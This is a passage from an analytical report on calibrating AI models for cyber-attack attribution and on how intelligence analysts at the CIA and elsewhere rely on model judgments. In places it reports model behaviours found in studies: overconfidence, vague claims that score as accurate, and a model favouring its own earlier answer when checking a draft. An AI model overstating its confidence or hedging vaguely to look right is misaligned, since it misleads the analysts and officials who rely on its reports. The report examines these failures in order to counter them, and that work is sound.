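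False flags show how serious this limit is. The model described earlier states 95% for 100 break-ins and is right in 89 of the 90 ordinary cases and four of the ten false flags. Correcting its confidence to match its record lowers every 95% to 93%. The model then looks perfectly calibrated, but it is still overconfident by 53 points in the cases where someone planted evidence.

A second model that reads each question and answer can make a finer correction. Damani and colleagues tried several such models, and the best came close to RLCR on familiar questions. On unfamiliar questions, the models' ECE ranged from 0.24 to 0.38, compared with 0.21 for RLCR, so the best was only slightly worse. However, this approach requires running two models.

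### Asking more than once

Another approach is to ask a model each question twice and have it decline to answer if its two answers are inconsistent. Kalai and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA with four models, each of which judged whether its own answers were consistent.

| Model | Right, one answer | Wrong, one answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
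| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

(The shares of wrong answers follow from the published scores with and without a one-point penalty for errors.)

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors made by three models and a third of those made by Claude Opus 4.5, which already declined to answer more often than the others. It also removed some of every model's right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When Kalai and colleagues told the models that a wrong answer would lose three points, all four still scored below zero without the check, which is worse than if they had declined every question. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may adapt better to a stated penalty.

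Repeating a question exposes only errors that vary between runs, and an error caused by a forged record would probably recur. Xie and colleagues add that reinforcement learning makes sampling less informative, because it concentrates a model's probability on fewer answers. Using models from several companies might help, unless the models share an error from the same copied report.

Repeated answers are more useful when the model's confidence reflects how likely it is to be right. Damani and colleagues had the RLCR model answer each question several times and gave its more confident answers more weight, which beat a simple majority vote. Averaging repeated confidence estimates for a single fixed answer brought a modest gain.

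### A model that hedges everything

Training against overconfidence can go too far and produce a model like the analyst who gave 60% for every break-in at the ministry. Those forecasts were perfectly calibrated but uninformative. Statisticians therefore also want forecasts to be sharp, with probabilities well away from the average when the evidence allows it.

The Brier score rewards justified sharpness. If a tester groups judgments by their stated probability, the score splits into three parts:

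Brier score = calibration error + b(1 − b) − resolution

Here b is the share of all judgments that proved true. The calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its judgments that proved true. Resolution is the average squared gap between that share and b. For the analyst who always says 60%, the sum is 0 + 0.24 − 0 = 0.24. For the analyst who says 80% in half the cases and 40% in the other half, and whose judgments prove true at those rates, it is 0 + 0.24 − 0.04 = 0.20.

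This makes RLCR's result less impressive. On the familiar questions, its Brier score was 0.21, while a model that was right just as often and always said "62%" would have scored 0.235. Most of the improvement from 0.37 therefore came from dropping unjustified certainty, which requires no ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The RLCR-trained model did have some of that ability. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, it was more confident in the right one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for the model rewarded only for correctness.

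Some recent models already hedge too much on particular tasks. In one version of the exam-answer test, Lee asked for a probability for each of the three possible writers. Claude Fable 5's first choice was right 99% of the time, but it gave the right writer an average probability of 59%. Asking for all three probabilities did not help the weak models either. DeepSeek V4 gave the right writer 25%, less than the one third it would have given by treating all three equally.

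A model can hedge by being vague, which its probabilities don't reveal. After the first stage of training, Band and colleagues' model wrote more accurate biographies than the version trained for factual correctness. They attribute this partly to its claims being less precise. An assessment that blames "an actor with an interest in the region" will nearly always be right. To prevent such vagueness, a tester should fix the questions before the model writes, such as which group broke in and whether a government ordered it.

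An agency might reasonably accept a little excess hedging to avoid false accusations. Tan and colleagues tested rewards that still favour honesty but penalise errors in one direction more heavily. In one of them, a right answer with confidence c earns c and a wrong one earns c + ln(1 − c). If the evidence supports 80%, stating 95% lowers this reward by an average of 0.127 points and stating 65% lowers it by 0.038, while under RLCR the loss is 0.0225 for either. The models trained with such rewards tended to be less overconfident. But on one set of difficult maths problems, accuracy on the easiest group was 33% with the logarithmic reward, against 53% with the reward for correctness alone, so training for caution may reduce accuracy.

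### When attackers change their habits

RLCR and linguistic calibration both carried over to new subjects to some extent, which is encouraging for agencies that can't train on real attributions. But moving from trivia to medicine is a mild test. The experiments with missing paragraphs are closer to intelligence work because the model has to detect that evidence is missing, though they don't include an adversary who replaces it with false evidence.

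Even a model that has learned to allow for false flags can become miscalibrated when attackers use them more often. Suppose a model is right in 95% of cases without forged evidence and 30% of cases with a forgery it can't detect. If 5% of its training cases contain such a forgery, it will be right about 92% of the time and can learn to report that level of confidence. If attackers then plant such forgeries in 30% of cases, the same model will be right only about 76% of the time, and its confidence will be 16 points too high.

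No reward can prevent this, because the model cannot detect a forgery that leaves no trace. As in the proposed test, the case file has to state how common forgeries are, and the training cases should vary that figure so the model learns to use it. Analysts would still have to revise the estimate as they discovered new false flags, and they would discover only some of them.

### What should the model practise on?

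Developers could train a model for attribution on invented cases, resolved forecasts or reports that experts have graded. Each teaches something different.

| Training material | What it can teach | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Invented cases | Weighing evidence, including planted evidence | The model learns the habits of whoever wrote the cases |
| Resolved forecasts | Real base rates and real uncertainty | No one is trying to deceive the forecaster |
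| Expert-graded reports | Judging sources and explaining analytic confidence | Graders disagree and may prefer assured wording |

Invented cases are unlimited in supply, and they also let developers penalise overconfidence at once. Suppose the evidence supports 70% and the model says 90%. If developers judge the answer by the outcome, the overconfident one scores better than a calibrated one in 70% of cases, with a squared error of 0.01 against 0.09, and worse in the other 30%, with 0.81 against 0.49. Overconfidence raises the squared error by 0.04 on average, but it takes about 80 such cases before that increase reaches twice its standard error. Invented cases are therefore the best starting point when labels are scarce, provided that different people write them and the groups' habits keep changing.

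Resolved forecasts are harder to game, since the questions and answers come from real events. Tan and colleagues cite work by Turtel and colleagues that applied outcome-based reinforcement learning to forecasting events. Forecasts would help check whether a model trained on invented cases is also calibrated about real ones.

A model could learn to state how good its sources are only from graded reports, because analytic confidence can't be scored against an outcome. But the grades are unreliable, and a model trained on the rubric based on ICD 203 would learn to leave out justified conditions. The reward models studied by Leng and colleagues had a similar bias towards high confidence scores.

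One of their remedies might help, and it needs no answer key. It removes the stated confidence from an answer before the reward model scores it, then raises the reward for high confidence if the answer is better than average and lowers it if the answer is worse. A related method, which retrains the reward model itself, reduced Llama 3 8B's ECE by about six points on school maths problems and made it slightly more accurate. However, a well-argued intelligence report based on thin evidence deserves a high grade but low confidence, so graders would have to rate the strength of the evidence separately from the quality of the argument.

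Agencies have more experience adjusting human judgments than training models to hedge. Researchers have recalibrated Canadian analysts' forecasts and averaged British analysts' probabilities, both with good results. Damani, Tan, Band and their colleagues worked on ordinary question answering, so using their methods on invented intrusions or graded intelligence reports is still a proposal. A first trial could train two copies of a model on invented intrusions, one with RLCR and the other with a reward for correctness alone, then test both on a kind of false flag that neither had seen.

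## What happens when analysts rely on a model's judgment?

An analyst with a model can reach a better judgment than either would alone, but only if the analyst has an independent view to compare with the model's. An analyst who just adopts the model's answer also adopts its mistakes, and the warnings that came with the answer may disappear before a policymaker reads the report. Most of what American officials have disclosed about analysts' use of models concerns plans and rules for intelligence analysis in general, so it is only indirect evidence about attribution.

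### The CIA's first machine-written report

In April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, disclosed that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that the agency had more than 300 AI projects the year before. It now plans to build AI "coworkers" into analysts' software to help draft key judgments, edit text, compare drafts with tradecraft standards and flag trends. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

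It is unclear how much people contributed to that first report. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes it as written without human involvement, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, citing Politico, calls it "fully autonomous". Defense One wrote only that the agency had used AI to generate it. Without knowing the report's subject or whether an officer checked the text before release, nobody outside the agency can tell how hard the task was or how well the model did it.

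Ellis said that the AI coworkers would not do analysts' thinking for them. But when a model drafts a key judgment, which is the main conclusion of an assessment, the analyst sees a suggested answer before reaching one independently, and that answer can bias the analyst's own judgment toward it. The promise is easier to keep when the model edits a judgment the analyst has already reached.

At an Amazon conference in June, CIA Director John Ratcliffe argued for adopting new technology quickly. The agency used to take up to 24 months to buy a new technology and then at least nine months to complete security checks, by which time the technology was out of date. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit* (2026), he promises to "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go", and adds that only people can decide which path to follow.

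Waiting to adopt a model also has drawbacks. The argument against waiting is strong for translation or document search, because users soon notice a bad tool. It is weaker for attribution, because an agency can correct only the mistakes it discovers, and a mistaken attribution may never come to light.

### A checker for the analyst's draft

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, designed its REASON programme around software that reviews drafts written by analysts. The software suggests evidence the analyst has missed, including contrary evidence, and points out strengths and weaknesses in the reasoning. IARPA's *REASON* compares the software to a grammar checker and rules out using it to write complete reports.

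The programme is partly a response to the Iraq estimate. Nearly all of the agencies' information about Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons plants came from one source, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023), citing a presidential commission's report, recounts that the agencies discounted or ignored contrary evidence and did not tell policymakers about signs that he was lying. IARPA planned nearly four years of development, with a separate team to test whether the systems improve analysts' reports. Its programme manager, Steven Rieber, was optimistic, but the agency said there was no guarantee of success. Neither of IARPA's descriptions includes test results.

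Gogleva and colleagues observed that models could find the telling result in a long record when they had each explanation's predictions, and the design makes use of this ability. Suggestions about evidence are also easy to check. If the software points the foreign ministry's analyst to a log entry that links the intrusion to a server only group B rents, the analyst can open the log. To check a drafted judgment that group A is 80% likely to be responsible, the analyst would have to go through the whole case again.

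Software that checks an analyst's draft can still mislead. People tend to treat a sentence without a red underline as correct, and an analyst might take the absence of suggestions as approval. A test of such a tool should therefore include drafts whose main flaw it cannot detect, to see whether analysts become less careful when it makes no suggestions. The software might also find contrary evidence more readily for some suspects than for others.

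### What readers learn from a label

The agencies' main written rule on AI, ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (January 2025), holds staff accountable for any analysis that draws on AI and requires that they be able to challenge and reject a model's findings. Agencies must tell recipients when AI has produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive, unless security or operational reasons prevent it. They must also audit their systems periodically and test for unexpected changes in performance.

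These duties may no longer apply. ODNI wrote the directive to advance NSM-25, a presidential memorandum of October 2024. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", without naming ICD 505. It ordered a new policy for governing AI within 90 days, after which agencies must revise their own rules. The new memorandum does not mention labelling and, according to Insurance Journal (2026), does not settle how much human involvement the use of AI requires. The Council on Foreign Relations says it places accountability within the chain of command rather than with outside regulators.

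The memorandum requires agencies to develop standard methods for testing AI. It defines reliability as a system's ability to perform "as required, without failure, under given conditions". An overconfident model can meet that definition if the requirements don't include calibration, so the test methods will matter more than the definition. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, who is responsible for much of this work, also took on the White House's AI portfolio in October (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*).

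The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and maps, already labels products made by AI with a template containing the words "machine-generated GEOINT". Its director told Freedberg (2025) that commanders and the president can see from the template that no human hands have touched the product. According to Federal News Network, a December 2024 ODNI standard for public and commercial sources also covers how to cite AI-generated reporting. In an example reproduced by the software company Babel Street, the citation names the AI platform and quotes the prompt.

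Such labels show readers where a text came from, but not how far to trust it. A reviewer can use the prompt to see whether the analyst suggested the answer, although the same prompt may produce a different answer the next day. If the CIA puts an AI coworker into every analyst's software, nearly every assessment could qualify as "substantially influenced" by AI, and the label would do little to distinguish them. A more useful label would record what the model did, such as translate a source, propose the suspects or set the probability.

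### The dispute among intelligence officers

The most serious worry about AI drafts is that fluent writing hides weak thinking. Analysts often discover a gap in their argument when they try to write it down. A model can fill the gap with a plausible sentence, so the analyst gets a coherent text without finding out where the evidence is weak. AURA's justification for blaming APT29, for example, read well, but the description fitted many groups. The model may also have framed the question and chosen the suspects, and an analyst who reviews only the conclusion will not notice this.

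Three essays in *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's journal, address this problem differently. In *AI and Expertise*, a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin describes intelligence as delegation. Policymakers cannot watch a foreign government deliberate, so they leave both the watching and the interpretation to an intelligence service. If that is right, relying on a judgment one cannot fully check is nothing new, and the useful question is which tasks to delegate and on what terms. The comparison with models is limited, though, because a minister can ask an analyst how they reached a conclusion and, over the years, learn whose judgment to trust. A model's account of its reasoning may not match how it reached the answer, and the agency may replace the model before it has a track record.

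In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, argues for a more radical change. He says agencies must rethink the craft around software or risk becoming obsolete before they know it. Attribution offers a good argument for this. When the ministry's analyst learns that group A's tool has leaked, software that stored the prior and the weight of each clue could immediately lower A's probability from 79% to 57% in every report that depends on it, whereas a printed assessment would stay the same.

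A related proposal in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, is to deliver a searchable log of the analysis instead of a finished document. Currently, the rejected explanations and the doubts about sources "do not travel with the document", and AI makes them easy to record. But a log is only useful if it reflects how the analyst reached the conclusion, and nine of the 25 British analysts who used ACH reached conclusions that did not match their own matrices. A model can also produce a longer log than any reviewer will read.

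In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, an analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, argues that digital platforms reward work that is fast and easy to read, which gradually makes deep understanding and restraint harder to sustain. This effect is unintended and rarely causes an immediate error. He wants analysts to choose their approach to a problem explicitly instead of letting the platform determine it.

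Edmondson's argument explains how an agency could lose something even if a pilot project goes well. It is difficult to test because the harm he describes seldom appears as a mistake. One test would be to give analysts the same invented cases under tight and loose deadlines, with and without a model, and compare how often they decline to name a suspect when the evidence is insufficient. If he is right, abstentions should fall most when analysts have both a model and a tight deadline.

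The three positions are more compatible than they appear. An agency could rebuild its reports as software, as Schlickenmaier wants, and still let analysts delegate the search for evidence but not the final probability. The positions do conflict over analysts' time, because any rule that makes an analyst think before consulting the model uses up some of the hours the model was supposed to save.

### When are two judgments better than one?

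An agency can combine an analyst's probability with a model's by averaging them. If a is the analyst's probability, m the model's and o the outcome (1 or 0), the squared error of the average is

((a + m)/2 − o)² = ½(a − o)² + ½(m − o)² − ¼(a − m)²

If an analyst averages their probability with a model's, the Brier score of the result is the average of their two scores minus a quarter of the mean squared difference between their probabilities. Suppose that over many break-ins the analyst has a Brier score of 0.20 and the model 0.18, and their probabilities typically differ by 28 percentage points. The averaged probabilities then score about 0.19 − 0.02 = 0.17, which is better than either.

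If the analyst reads the model's answer first and adopts it every time, both score 0.18, and averaging their answers doesn't improve the score. The report will show that the analyst and the model agree, and a reader may mistake this for corroboration.

Averaging beats the better judge alone only when the bonus is larger than the error added by including the weaker one. If the model improved to 0.10 while the analyst's score of 0.20 and their typical disagreement stayed the same, the average would score 0.13, worse than the model alone. An equal average therefore works best when the two are about equally good, as the professional forecasters and the best bots were on Metaculus in summer 2026. Once a model is far ahead, the analyst can contribute more by adding information it lacks, such as an informant's report, than by giving a second opinion on the same file.

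Analysts are more likely to accept or overrule a model's judgment than to average it with their own. Suppose a model names the right group in 80 of 100 cases and the analyst overrules it in 20. If the model was right in 12 of those 20 and the analyst is right in six, the team gets 74 cases right, fewer than the model alone, even though a human reviewed every case. Human review helps only if the analyst can tell which answers to reject.

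### Does stated uncertainty help?

A model's stated uncertainty can help readers if it is well calibrated, as it did in the experiment by Band and colleagues, though their questions were not about attribution.

Poorly calibrated uncertainty may be worse than none, because it leads analysts to check the wrong cases. In Lee's exam-answer test, GPT-4o was more confident when it was wrong. An analyst who reviewed only the answers such a model was unsure about would miss its worst errors.

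Analysts also need to know what a model's number means. *Understanding AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026), a primer for intelligence analysts, says that most of them get little training in what AI outputs represent or how to evaluate them. It argues that they don't need to know how to build the tools. For attribution, they should at least know that a model's 90% is a likelihood and that it may reflect old news reports more than the case file. They should also know how often the model's earlier 90% judgments were correct. NSPM-11 orders a training curriculum on the capabilities and limits of AI, which could cover these points.

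### How 70% becomes a fact

Several people handle an assessment, and each can make it a little more certain for a sensible reason. Suppose a model is examining a break-in at a ministry that came from an internet address group A once used. There is an 80% chance that A still controls the address. If it does, A is 85% likely to be responsible, and if not, only 10%. The probability that A is responsible is therefore 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 70%.

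| Who | What they write or say | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A is 70% likely to be responsible: 85% if it still controls the address, 10% if not. | |
| Analyst | If A still controls the address, it is very likely responsible. | The overall figure and the second case are gone |
| Editor | A is very likely responsible. | The condition is gone |
| Minister | We know that A did it. | The likelihood is gone |

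An analyst accurately reports a model's 70% estimate, which is in the middle of "likely" on the ICD 203 scale. An editor then removes a clause to save space, and a minister who wants to be clear in public states the judgment as a certainty, though no one has added evidence. The minister may also not know that the 70% came from a model.

People already drop caveats, as they did with the doubts about Curveball and in ODNI's release on the "lab-leak origins" of COVID-19. Using models adds more steps where this can happen. One model may summarise the incoming reports, another draft the judgment and a third shorten it for a briefing, and each can leave out a condition that looked minor.

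Repeated checks can also create false reassurance. The CIA's planned AI coworkers will both draft key judgments and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. If the same model does both, its approval adds little assurance, since it may repeat its original mistake. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models also tend to be more confident in an answer presented as their own. A check by a different model would be better, and a check by an analyst who has not seen the first answer would be better still.

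### Working rules

The simplest protection is for the ministry's analyst to write down a probability for each suspect before reading the model's answer, and a revised one afterwards. This preserves the disagreement that makes a second judgment valuable. It also lets the agency score the analyst's first estimate, the model's estimate and the revision. If the revisions score worse than the model's estimates, analysts are overruling the model in the wrong cases.

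The rule takes time, and an analyst who has committed to a suspect in writing may defend that choice against good evidence. Analysts would find it easier to change their minds if their agency kept the first estimate out of the report and judged them on the revised one. To save time, the agency could apply the rule to a random sample of routine cases and to every judgment that might lead to a public accusation.

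The report should also list the hypotheses the analyst rejected. One line for each would be enough, giving its probability and the strongest evidence against it, such as "Group B: 20%. B has never used this tool, but the tool leaked last year." A minister who reads this line knows that the case against B is weak. An editor can still delete the line, so the reporting software should store the likelihood, its conditions and the analytic confidence in separate fields, and prompt for a reason when somebody removes one. ICD 505 already calls for agencies to keep AI outputs traceable to their inputs as far as practicable.

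Reviewers need to be tested, just as models do. If a model's drafts are right 95% of the time, someone who approves all of them without reading will also be right 95% of the time, and the agency cannot easily tell this person from a careful reviewer. To check, it can add drafts with known errors to the queue, such as an attribution that depends on a leaked tool or a forged file record, and remove them before they reach a reader. If the model is wrong in 10% of cases and reviewers catch 60% of the planted errors, about 4% of the released attributions will still be wrong. This assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones and that reviewers correct what they catch.

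The agency has to keep all these records after the model and the analysts who used it are gone. An indictment in 2030 may let the agency check an attribution it made in 2026. It will be using other software by then, and it can score the judgment only if someone kept the original probability, the evidence available at the time and a note of who or what supplied each part.
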